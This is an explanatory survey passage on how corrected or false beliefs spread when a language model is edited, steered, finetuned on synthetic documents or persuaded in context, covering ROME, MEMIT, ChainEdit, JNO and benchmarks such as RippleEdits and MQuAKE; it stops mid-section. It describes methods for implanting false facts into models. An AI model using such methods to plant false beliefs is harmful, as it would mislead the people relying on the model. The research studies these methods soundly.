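# Do corrected beliefs spread consistently when a language model is edited, steered, retrained or argued with?

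## What it means to change a model's belief, and four ways to do it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn many claims about the world from their training text. Some of these are wrong or out of date. Developers can change one by rewriting a few of the model's internal numbers, by adding something to its internal state while it runs, by training it further, or by telling it the new fact in the conversation. Getting the model to give the new answer is usually the easy part. But claims are connected, so a correction should also change whatever follows from it and leave everything else alone. Whether it does, and whether it lasts, depends a good deal on the method.

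Researchers mostly study belief change with claims they know to be false. The standard example is "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) wrote this claim into the model GPT-J by changing a small set of its weights.

### Weights, activations and the prompt

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model runs. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model used in much of the early editing work, has 1.5 billion weights, and current models have far more.

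The weights sit in layers, and the text passes through the layers in order. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers for every token. These are its activations, or hidden states. A layer adds to the list and does not replace it, as Meng and colleagues set out in an equation:

state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's state separately. Each layer only adds to the state, so the state is a running total across the layers, which researchers call the residual stream. The model computes its prediction from the final total.

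*But is it really in Rome?*, an online investigation of the GPT-J edit and others like it, explains how the model completes the text "The Eiffel Tower is located in". At the word "Tower", MLPs in the early and middle layers write many facts about the tower into the residual stream, because the model has not yet reached the words that show a location is needed. Attention at the last word then retrieves the location. There are therefore at least two places to intervene, the weights that produce the facts and the stream that carries them.

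Training adjusts the model's weights. The developer runs the model on a piece of text, measures how much probability it gave to each actual next token, and changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. Each change is called a gradient step. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text (pretraining), and any later training on a smaller set is called finetuning. Finetuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them, stored as two thin matrices that are multiplied together. A rank-16 LoRA correction to a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has about 262,000 numbers, compared with 67 million in the matrix itself.

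The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers. It includes the user's message, the conversation so far and often a system prompt, meaning instructions that the developer puts first. A prompt changes the model's activations but not its weights.

### Belief as consistent behaviour

Most of these studies define belief by behaviour: a model believes a claim if it consistently answers, reasons and acts in accordance with it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) write that when they say a model believes something, "we mean that it behaves as if it does". This definition assumes nothing about inner experience. Consistency matters because a model that answers "Rome" when a user asks for the city, but then books the user a train to Paris, has changed its answer without changing its belief. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs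 of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) accordingly ask a model for its stance on a question and also give it a task in which its choice of tool or action implies a stance. For example, a model that supports veganism should pick the vegan restaurant.

A behavioural definition of belief is practical because nobody can yet look a belief up in the weights. There is also some evidence that attributing beliefs to models helps predict their behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models cases with an unknown yes-or-no fact, such as whether a given player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf. They asked for 16 different outputs per case, including probabilities, plain decisions and bets at stated odds. From some of these outputs they inferred a degree of belief between 0 and 1, then used it to predict the rest. The predictions put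 cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but were much worse for weaker ones. This trend fits an earlier result from Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), who found belief-like qualities only to a limited extent in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*. Researchers still disagree about whether models have settled beliefs for a correction to spread through.

A known flaw in this definition is that a model can satisfy it by pretending to believe a claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* tried to implant a false claim about honey going bad and scored the result on four standard belief tests, some multiple-choice and some open-ended. The unmodified model scored 100% on all four when a system prompt told it to pretend to believe the claim. Sutradhar and Roger partly address this problem by failing any response that attributes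 the fact to the prompt, but a model can also learn to omit the attribution. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures "belief depth" by testing whether the model uses the claim in related reasoning, whether the claim survives challenge, and how its representation in the activations compares with that of genuine knowledge. The last comparison uses truth probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to distinguish statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false, using only the activations.

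### The four interventions

*Weight editing* changes a small, chosen part of the weights, in the Eiffel Tower case one matrix in one layer. The developer supplies a sentence and its new ending, and the edit is present in every later conversation with that copy of the model. Editing is quick, and current methods often need no more than 20 to 40 gradient steps, according to *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024). *But is it really in Rome?* puts the original method's limit at about ten edits before the model's performance degrades, while a successor that spreads each change over five or six layers can make thousands.

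In *activation steering*, the developer picks a layer and adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the residual stream there whenever the model runs. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when the developer stops adding the direction. A common way to find a direction is to run the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as true and false statements, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues shifted activations along a true-versus-false direction and so changed which statements the model judged true. Steering requires some labelled examples, access to the model's internals and some trial and error over how hard to push, but no training. However, a general direction for "true" is too broad for changing only where the model believes one tower is,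 so a developer who wants to do that would need a direction specific to that belief.

*Synthetic document finetuning* (SDF) is further training on many generated documents that all take the claim for granted, such as a Rome guidebook with a chapter on the tower or a news story about Roman officials repainting it. The change is stored in the weights and lasts, as an edit does. SDF takes the most resources of the four methods, and each new set of facts needs a new training run. Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 such documents for each fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The honey experiment made three passes through 10,000 documents.

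*In-context persuasion* puts the new claim in the prompt, as a bare statement, a document or an argument over several turns. Its effect ends when the text drops out of the conversation, unless a memory feature carries it into the next one. It requires no training, but the model has to process the added text every time. The wording also matters. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, find that models revise their answers more readily when information appears better supported. To give prompting a fair chance, Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective.

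### What should follow if the tower is in Rome

Suppose one of these methods has worked and the model now puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Some of its other answers should move.

| Question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the tower in? | France | Italy |
| What other sights are near it? | Les Invalides | The Colosseum, say |
| How does one get there from Berlin? | By travelling to Paris | By travelling to Rome |
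| What time zone is it in? | Central European | Central European |
| How tall is it? | 330 metres | 330 metres |
| Who built it? | Gustave Eiffel's company | Gustave Eiffel's company |
| Where is the Louvre? | Paris | Paris |
| Where is the Champ de Mars, the park at its foot? | Paris | Unclear |
| Which city held the 1889 World's Fair, for which it went up? | Paris | Unclear |

A correct answer to the time zone question is no evidence that the edit has spread, because Paris and Rome are in the same time zone. Someone writing a test could easily miss this, since time zones depend on location.

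The unclear rows reflect a problem in the question, not in any model, because nobody has said whether workmen moved the tower to Rome or Eiffel built it there. The answers about the park and the fair depend on which happened. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), which uses this edit in its instructions to human raters, gives one model passage that keeps the Champ de Mars in Paris and another that puts it in Rome. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues think the difficulty is general. A bare instruction like "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source or context, and many simple changes are compatible with several possible worlds. For example, saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't settle what the new address is. Slocum and colleagues avoid this problem by writing a "universe context" for each false fact, several paragraphs about a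 world in which it holds, so that the main consequences are settled in advance.

One standard measure is *efficacy*, which is success on the edited statement itself. Meng and colleagues count an edit as effective if, after "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris". Another is *paraphrase success*, which makes the same comparison on other wordings of the prompt.

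*Locality*, which many papers call specificity, means that unrelated beliefs stay as they were. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the usual test asks about other things that really are in Paris and checks that the model still rates "Paris" as more likely than "Rome". This catches failures that efficacy doesn't measure. When Meng and colleagues finetuned GPT-J in the ordinary way on single false statements, efficacy was 100%, but the model got nearly 90% of the neighbour questions wrong. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) makes the test harder by putting the edited sentence directly before the neighbour question, because side effects are more likely to show when the new claim has just appeared in the context.

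*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) treats a model's knowledge as a web of subject–relation–object facts. It defines the *ripple effect* of an edit as the set of other facts the model must add, change or drop to match the new state of the world. Some edits have much larger ripple effects than others. Moving the city of Rome to France would also change the Colosseum's country and the local language, while giving the musician Prince another sibling would change very few other facts. The paper's tests stay within two steps of the edit. If the edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one test would be a simple logical inference, that the tower is in Italy because Rome is. Others would be multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts, such as "What is the official language of the country where the Eiffel Tower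 stands?" Another test would refer to the tower by a different name, "the Iron Lady".

By these standards, the original edit partly succeeded. Meng and colleagues report that the edited model, given a prompt about travelling to the tower from Berlin, continued as if the destination were Rome and placed Roman sights nearby. *But is it really in Rome?* then tested prompts that left out the tower's name. Asked about Rome's famous sights, the edited model talked about the Colosseum, and when prompted about Paris, it still placed the tower there.

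*Reversion* is the loss of a correction, whether the old belief returns or something else replaces it. After a later round of training, for example, the model may place the tower in Paris again, or in London. Reversion can also happen within a conversation. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the implanted fact over four turns. Models that had the fact only from a prompt often abandoned it.

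### Why researchers implant falsehoods

Researchers often study correction by teaching models false statements, because this makes the effect of the intervention easier to see. A model that gives the correct answer "Paris" after being taught it may already have known it, but if it gives the false answer "Rome" after being taught that, the intervention is almost certainly the cause. Earlier benchmarks made editing look easier than it was, because they often tested new answers that the model already rated as likely. Meng and colleagues therefore built a set of 21,919 false statements that start with low scores compared with the true ones. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer in only 22% of cases.

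The method leaves open whether it can replace a false belief with a true one, which is what most people want from a correction. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues point out that almost all evaluations of editing turn true outputs into false ones, and that in the 2021 study by Hase and others, injecting falsehoods proved easier than fixing mistakes. This is a little surprising, because a false answer like "Rome" conflicts with everything else the model has learned about Paris, while a true correction should fit its other beliefs. One possible explanation is that a well-informed model's errors are mostly about obscure subjects, where it has few related beliefs to support a correction.

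Some of the evidence should still carry over. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues that, to a model, an update that contradicts its prior knowledge looks like a false fact whether or not it is true. If so, the Rome edit is a fair stand-in for news, such as a change of president, that overturns something the model had right, but a poorer one for correcting a misconception the model has always held.

Two papers test editing on errors that models actually make. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) takes questions from three established question-answering datasets, edits models on the ones they got wrong and re-tests them with a standard evaluation tool, because success on artificial benchmarks has not been shown to hold in real use. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) collects more than 6,000 false answers that models gave across 26 topics, and finds that earlier benchmarks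 do not reflect how well editing methods correct them. Most methods did poorly, including on robustness and on questions that require reasoning from the corrected fact. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues suggest testing on events that took place after a model's training data ends, since those facts are true and the model cannot already know them. They doubt, though, that such facts are typical of the old, misunderstood ones that most need fixing.

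## The view that weight edits change one answer and not its consequences

Weight editing changes the model less than the other three methods do, and its critics hold that it changes the model's beliefs just as little. In their view, the edited model gives the new answer to most wordings of the question but otherwise behaves as before. Two benchmarks from 2023 made this the usual view. Cohen and colleagues, who built one of them, concluded that edits mostly make surface-level changes, "without propagating to other related facts". Zhong, Wu and colleagues wrote in *MQuAKE* (2023) that editors "fail catastrophically" on multi-hop questions. The way an edit is made partly explains these failures.

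### How an edit works

Most of the editing methods in this debate use an approach called locate-then-edit, which finds the part of the network that supplies a fact and changes the weights there. Meng and colleagues find that part by causal tracing, which compares three kinds of run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers representing the subject's tokens, so the model usually loses the answer. In the third kind of run, they keep the noise but restore the activation from the clean run at one token and one layer at a time. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation carried information about the fact.

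Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs, which had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the tracing on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and found the same site, so the result isn't specific to GPT-2. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that the place where tracing finds a fact isn't necessarily the best place to edit it, and Park and Jo chose their layers by trying them out.

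An MLP has two weight matrices. The first turns a token's state into a long list of activations, and the second, W, turns that list into the MLP's output, which is added to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat the list as a key k and the output as a value v, so that W acts as a store of key-value pairs with Wk ≈ v. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the key identifies the tower and the value holds the facts the model has stored about it, including that it is in Paris.

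Their editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), writes one new pair into this store. To get the key k\*, they run the subject's name after 50 short random prefixes and average the results. To get the value v\*, they search for the MLP output that makes "Rome" most likely as the completion, with a penalty that keeps the model's predictions for "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to the originals, so that the tower remains a tower. Up to this point no weight has changed. They then compute the new matrix:

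Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C = KKᵀ is a summary of how keys usually vary, which they estimate from Wikipedia text. The top of the fraction is the gap between what the layer returns now and what it should return. Multiplying out gives Ŵk\* = v\* exactly. For any other key k, the output moves by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

so a key that barely overlaps with the tower's, on this measure, gets almost none of the change. Among all updates that store the new pair, this one disturbs the old pairs least in the least-squares sense. The name comes from the form of the update, a column of numbers times a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.

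ROME did very well on the tests of the time. In GPT-J it reached 99.9% efficacy and 99.1% paraphrase success, and the model still got 78.9% of neighbour questions right, compared with 83.0% before editing.

But the formula also suggests why an edit might not change a fact's consequences. The edit takes effect when the key at some token resembles k\*, normally just after the tower's name appears. Nothing in the update concerns Italy, the Colosseum or trains from Berlin. Answers about them can change only if later layers read "Rome" from the residual stream and use it.

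Two successors, MEMIT and *AlphaEdit* (2024), add capacity and protection for existing knowledge, but neither does anything to carry an edit to its consequences. MEMIT takes a batch of facts, finds a key and a target value for each, solves for one update that approximately fits them all, and applies it across several neighbouring layers. *AlphaEdit* adds a constraint to protect existing knowledge. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this constraint. Let K₀ be a matrix of keys for knowledge the developer wants to keep. *AlphaEdit* builds a projector P onto the directions orthogonal to those keys and allows only updates Δ that satisfy Δ = ΔP. Then ΔK₀ = 0, so the layer returns the same value as before for every key in K₀. In principle, the projection could even stop a consequence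 from being updated, because the edit cannot change what the model looks up under a protected key.

### The evidence from 2023

Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, RippleEdits, scores an edit on six criteria. Their running example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Yes |
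| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
| Preservation | Which siblings does Prince have apart from Carminowe? | No |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

The paper gives the benchmark's size as 5,000 edits, although its three subsets (2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects) add up to 4,000. Each edit has between 19 and 27 test questions on average. A question counts only if the edit itself succeeded and the model already knew the relevant facts, so missing knowledge can't explain a failure.

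Average scores for the weight editors fell between 38% and 66%. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each kind of composition, and MEMIT was within three points of ROME throughout. MEND, which trains a second network to turn finetuning gradients into weight changes, did better on logical generalisation (39.1%) but worse on the two kinds of composition (17.0% and 13.6%). Scores on aliases were at least 86.8% in every setting. With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalisation was 53.8% for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because popular subjects have more facts attached to them, which is discouraging, since beliefs with many connections are often the ones most worth correcting.

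The errors don't quite fit the critics' summary, though. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each of three models after ROME edits. The model had kept its old answer in only 20.5 to 27% of them. In the rest, it either declined to answer, with text like "unknown" or "a mystery", or produced something wrong or irrelevant. So the failed edits usually did change the model's answer about the consequence, but not to the correct one.

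Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, MQuAKE, asks questions that chain two to four facts. In one case the edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is then in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, and the answer should change from Emeryville to Beijing. Each case comes in three wordings, and one right answer is enough. These are the results for GPT-J when the team edited the facts for one case at a time:

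| Editor | Edited facts recalled | Cases with every fact in the chain recalled | Multi-hop questions right | Multi-hop with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Finetuning of one layer | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

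After MEMIT edits, the model could state every link of the chain in 91.3% of cases but gave the right final answer in only 7.0% (middle columns). Part of that gap existed before editing, since the unedited model could state every link but gave the right final answer in only 40.5% of cases. The rest of the gap, more than 30 points, appeared after the edits.

### What later models and editors score

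These early results come from outdated models, but results on newer models are not much different. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the popular-subject part of RippleEdits on Llama-3-8B. MEMIT inserted the requested fact 99.8% of the time, but the edited model answered only 18.6% of the logical generalisation questions correctly, and 34.3% of the questions on the two kinds of composition together. LoRA finetuning on the fact reached 23.7% and 41.7%. With MEMIT, the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B got 22.1% on logical generalisation, so extra parameters did not help here, although Cohen and colleagues had found that ROME's edits spread better in larger models. The newer tests only cover models up to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how well edits spread in models many times that size.

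Huang and colleagues recently reported a much higher figure. They applied five editors, including ROME and *AlphaEdit*, to GPT-J and tested it on consequences they had generated by rule. When only the requested fact was edited, the model got 62.5% of the consequences right on average. Progress in models can't explain this, because GPT-J and ROME are both old. The choice of questions probably does, since in the 2023 data the choice of subjects alone moved ROME's score on GPT-J from 5.5% to 53.8%. A single percentage for how far edits spread is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which consequences were tested.

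### Why the consequences do not follow

Suppose a model is edited to say that the capital of Spain is Hartford. It answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, looked for the reason inside the unedited GPT-J. They decoded the hidden state at the question's last token layer by layer, as though each layer were the final one. In two-step questions, the unnamed middle term (here "Spain") peaked in layers 15 to 17 and the final answer in layers 21 to 24.

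They then suppressed the middle term in the hidden state. This lowered the probability of the right answer, most clearly in layers 17 to 19, while suppressing an unrelated word had little effect. When they repeated the experiment on MLP outputs, the effect was clearest in layers 17 to 21. The model therefore seems able to look up Spain's capital in two places. Early MLPs retrieve facts about Spain at the word "Spain" if the prompt contains it, but if the model has to infer "Spain", deeper MLPs retrieve them at the end of the question. An ordinary edit changes the early layers and leaves "Madrid" in the deep ones.

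This would also explain why, in the MQuAKE results, written reasoning raised the ROME-edited model's score from 7.4% to 19.9% but did nothing for the unedited GPT-J. Once the model has written that Picasso was a citizen of Spain, the name "Spain" is in the text and the edited lookup applies again.

If the explanation is right, the best layer to edit should depend on where the new fact comes in the question. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, using 599 two-step questions. They again used GPT-J, with prompts that steered it towards answering directly.

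| Layers edited | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% |

As predicted, an early edit helps when the model needs the fact in the first step, and a late edit helps a little when it needs the fact in the second. The late edit does badly overall partly because it depends on the exact wording. After an edit at layer 20, the model recalled the new fact in about 30% of rephrased direct questions. Writing the same fact into six layers avoids both problems and raises second-step accuracy tenfold. But it is nearly useless as a repair, because the share of neighbouring facts left intact fell from 76.3% to 17.0% and the model's text became repetitive. The improvement is still fairly persuasive evidence for the explanation, though two-thirds of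 the questions still failed, so the choice of layer can't be the only cause.

Meng and colleagues also say that ROME's edits work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. The key comes from the subject's name, so a prompt that starts with the city has a different key. That fits the Eiffel Tower edit, after which GPT-J still put the tower in Paris whenever the prompt began with Paris.

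A more general account is that an edit spreads to whatever shares its weights. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measure the sharing with gradients. The gradient for a fact lists, for every weight, how a small change would affect the probability of the right answer. Their index for two facts x and y is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

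GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer to x | question x), ∇P(answer to y | question y))

An index near 1 means that the same weight changes would strengthen both answers, and an index near 0 means that the two answers are largely unrelated. For ROME and MEMIT edits on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, the index correlated with success on the consequences, with a coefficient of up to 0.85.

An edit can change answers that share weights with the edited fact but don't follow from it logically, and it can miss answers that do follow. Qin and colleagues edit a model to say that the actor Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. The model should now infer that he speaks Arabic, but when asked for his language it often answers "Syria". The gradient for "Syria" as an answer to that question was closer to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. The model also completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen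 of" with "Syria", because a fact and its negation have very similar gradients and the edit makes both more likely. In a bilingual model, an edit in one language mostly failed to show up in the other, and the gradient similarity between the two languages was near zero.

Qin and colleagues attribute all three failures to low similarity. That doesn't fit the negation case, where similarity is high and the edit spreads when it shouldn't. They say their evidence is only a correlation, and they offer no way to use it to make edits spread better. Their account is consistent with the layer explanation, though, because two lookups that use MLPs at different depths would have dissimilar gradients.

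### The reply: edit the consequences as well

Some editing researchers accept that an edit won't update the facts that follow from it, and conclude that the developer can work out those facts beforehand and edit them too.

ChainEdit, Dong and colleagues' system, does this with logical rules. It first searches Wikidata, a large public database of facts, for regular patterns linking relations. For example, the country of a person's birthplace is usually the person's nationality. This search yields 3,120 candidate rules. The language model rates each rule, and ChainEdit keeps those rated true or usually true, with some further selection by hand. Suppose the developer changes the US president to Donald Trump. ChainEdit finds the rule that the first lady is the president's spouse, prompts the model for the name of Trump's spouse, and uses the answer to create a second edit making Melania Trump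 the first lady. An ordinary editing method then writes both facts into the weights together.

With this addition, MEMIT's logical generalisation score on Llama-3-8B rose from 18.6% to 58.7%. Success on the requested edit fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT stores all the new facts about one person under nearly the same key, so they interfere with each other. A variant that merges such facts kept the success rate at 98.2% and reached 61.5% on logical generalisation. Dong and colleagues point out that RippleEdits penalises a model whose intermediate facts differ from Wikidata's, even if it reasons correctly from them. When they kept only questions whose intermediate facts matched the model's, the merged variant scored 71.0% with ChainEdit and 19.5% without. This strengthens their case and weakens the defence of plain editing, since a lack of background knowledge evidently didn't cause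 the plain edits' low score.

Huang and colleagues think that editing a list of consequences one by one misses something, because the new facts interfere with each other and with the facts that should stay. Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), collects the edit, its consequences and some nearby facts to preserve, and chooses all the new values at once by minimising

Σ −log P(new answerᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

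The first term favours values that produce the right new answers. The second penalises large changes, more heavily when a fact's key is close to the key of something the developer wants to keep (dᵢ measures that closeness). The last term draws two values together when their keys are close (sᵢⱼ is large), because a single matrix can't easily return very different outputs for nearly identical inputs. JNO then checks whether the chosen values produce the new answers, and rejects the edit if too many fail. It rejected 3.7% of edits on Llama-3-8B. It makes the remaining edits with *AlphaEdit*'s projection.

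In Huang and colleagues' main comparison, the competing editors also receive the listed consequences and edit them. Their scores therefore belong beside ChainEdit's improved figures and not beside its baselines. For Llama-3-8B on the popular subjects in RippleEdits:

| What the developer edits | Editor | Logical generalisation | Multi-hop reasoning | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requested fact | MEMIT | 18.6% | 34.3% | Dong and colleagues |
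| The fact and its listed consequences | MEMIT | 58.7% | 37.4% | Dong and colleagues |
| The fact and its listed consequences | MEMIT | 58.3% | 38.9% | Huang and colleagues |
| The fact and its listed consequences | Best competitor on each measure | 63.1% | 49.3% | Huang and colleagues |
| The fact and its listed consequences | JNO | 72.1% | 58.2% | Huang and colleagues |

Dong and colleagues undid each edit before making the next, while Huang and colleagues let batches of ten edits accumulate. MEMIT scored almost the same under both procedures, which is reassuring. On logical generalisation, making the list raised MEMIT's score by about 40 points, and JNO scored about 9 points higher than its best competitor. JNO was also better than its competitors at leaving other facts alone, but scored about three points lower on the requested edits.

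### Does a list of consequences count as propagation?

There is a decent argument that it does. If having a belief means behaving consistently, it shouldn't matter whether the model inferred a consequence or an editor inferred it and wrote it into the model. In ChainEdit, the model also does part of the work by checking the rules and supplying the missing names. And for a developer who only wants the model to name the first lady correctly, the distinction makes no practical difference.

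However, Dong and colleagues mined rules for the same relations that RippleEdits tests, such as nationality and kinship, so many of the "consequences" in the test are facts that ChainEdit had just edited. Correct answers to these show only that editors can change one answer at a time, which was not in dispute. The multi-hop questions are a fairer test, because the rules target them less directly. On those questions, ChainEdit raised scores by 3 points with MEMIT, 6 with the merged variant and 9 with LoRA, compared with around 40 on logical generalisation in each case.

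In another experiment, they put the intermediate fact into the prompt and kept the same editing method, without ChainEdit. The merged variant's multi-hop score rose from 33.2% to 68.4%, but its logical generalisation rose only from 19.3% to 33.1%. This suggests that an edited model can often combine the new fact with another one in the prompt, but rarely applies a rule like "the first lady is the president's spouse" to the changed fact without help.

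JNO's multi-hop score of 58.2% is better evidence of propagation, since competing methods had the same lists and did worse. But Huang and colleagues build their lists with rules of the same kind. They acknowledge that holding more of the affected facts out of the lists would make a stronger test, and that a finite list cannot guarantee the right result for facts outside it.

Lists of consequences also get long, because each derived fact has consequences of its own. Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits may grow exponentially as the rule set expands. The rules also don't always determine what follows from an edit. If an edit makes two people siblings, either one's father could become the father of both. ChainEdit can represent both possibilities, but someone still has to choose between them.

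Listing consequences therefore looks like a sensible repair where they are few and regular, as with family relations or holders of public office. It gives much less reason to think that the model now reasons from the new belief. A developer who edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can add Italy and the Colosseum to the list, but not every travel plan or history essay in which the tower's location will matter. In those cases the model has to draw the inference itself.

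## The view that training on many documents gives a belief the model reasons from

Supporters of synthetic document finetuning (SDF) think a model can draw those inferences itself if training presents the new claim in enough different settings. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) described the pipeline that most later work adapts, and reported that a model trained this way typically behaves as if the claim were true, even when it is false. Slocum and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, think this works because "diverse documents force broad integration into existing knowledge". This was a fairly bold claim in 2025, since earlier attempts to teach models facts by further training had mostly produced models that could only recite them.

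### Why ordinary finetuning looked unpromising

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people. One set put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and another put the name first. Each set had 30 facts in 30 wordings, all in that set's order. After training on the description-first set, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions, but the right description for only 0.1% of names. After training on the name-first set, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0% in the other. In that other direction, the correct name was no more probable than a random one, so the model had not learned the reverse fact even weakly. Larger models and a much bigger dataset made no difference.

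When "A is B" was in the prompt, however, GPT-4 could easily conclude that B is A. Later work traced at least part of the problem to the way models are trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports scores on one reversal test of 0% for Llama, which learns only to predict the next token, and about 80% for GLM, which also learns to fill in gaps in a text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than models trained the standard way.

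*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) used invented places to show a more general weakness of paraphrasing. The researchers taught models pairs of facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lions, using ten sentence templates for each fact. Llama 3 8B then answered every direct question correctly. On questions that combined two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, it was right only 38.8% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter version did no better (35.0%). The models had mainly learned which words go together. They gave the capital's name about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after the same words without "not", a confusion that weight edits also cause.

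### Two early repairs

If a model reasons well from a claim in its prompt, one option is to train it to behave as though the claim were always there. Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023) did this in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*. They used two copies of a model, a teacher with the new information in its prompt and a student without it. They first had a model write continuations of the new information, then trained the student to match the teacher's predictions at every token of those texts, by minimising

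Σ KL( P_teacher(next token | claim, text so far) ‖ P_student(next token | text so far) )

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the claim is that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and a training text reads "From the tower, visitors can walk to the". The teacher has the claim in its context and gives "Colosseum" a high probability, so the student learns to do the same. This training spread new information to related questions better than ordinary finetuning or gradient-based editing did. However, the student can learn only the consequences that the teacher infers and that come up in the training texts.

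*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024), by Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues, starts from a trusted statement and prompts the model to write further statements that follow from it or contradict it. The model then judges which of these are true, given the trusted statement, and trains on the ones it accepts. ChainEdit does something similar for weight edits, but it relies on rules from a database, whereas this method lets the model generate any implication. It improved accuracy on several tests, including MQuAKE's multi-hop questions and the reversal facts.

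### How the document pipeline works

SDF goes further in the same direction, with whole documents in place of single statements. One of Wang and colleagues' claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F and not the usual 350°F. For a claim like this, the steps are:

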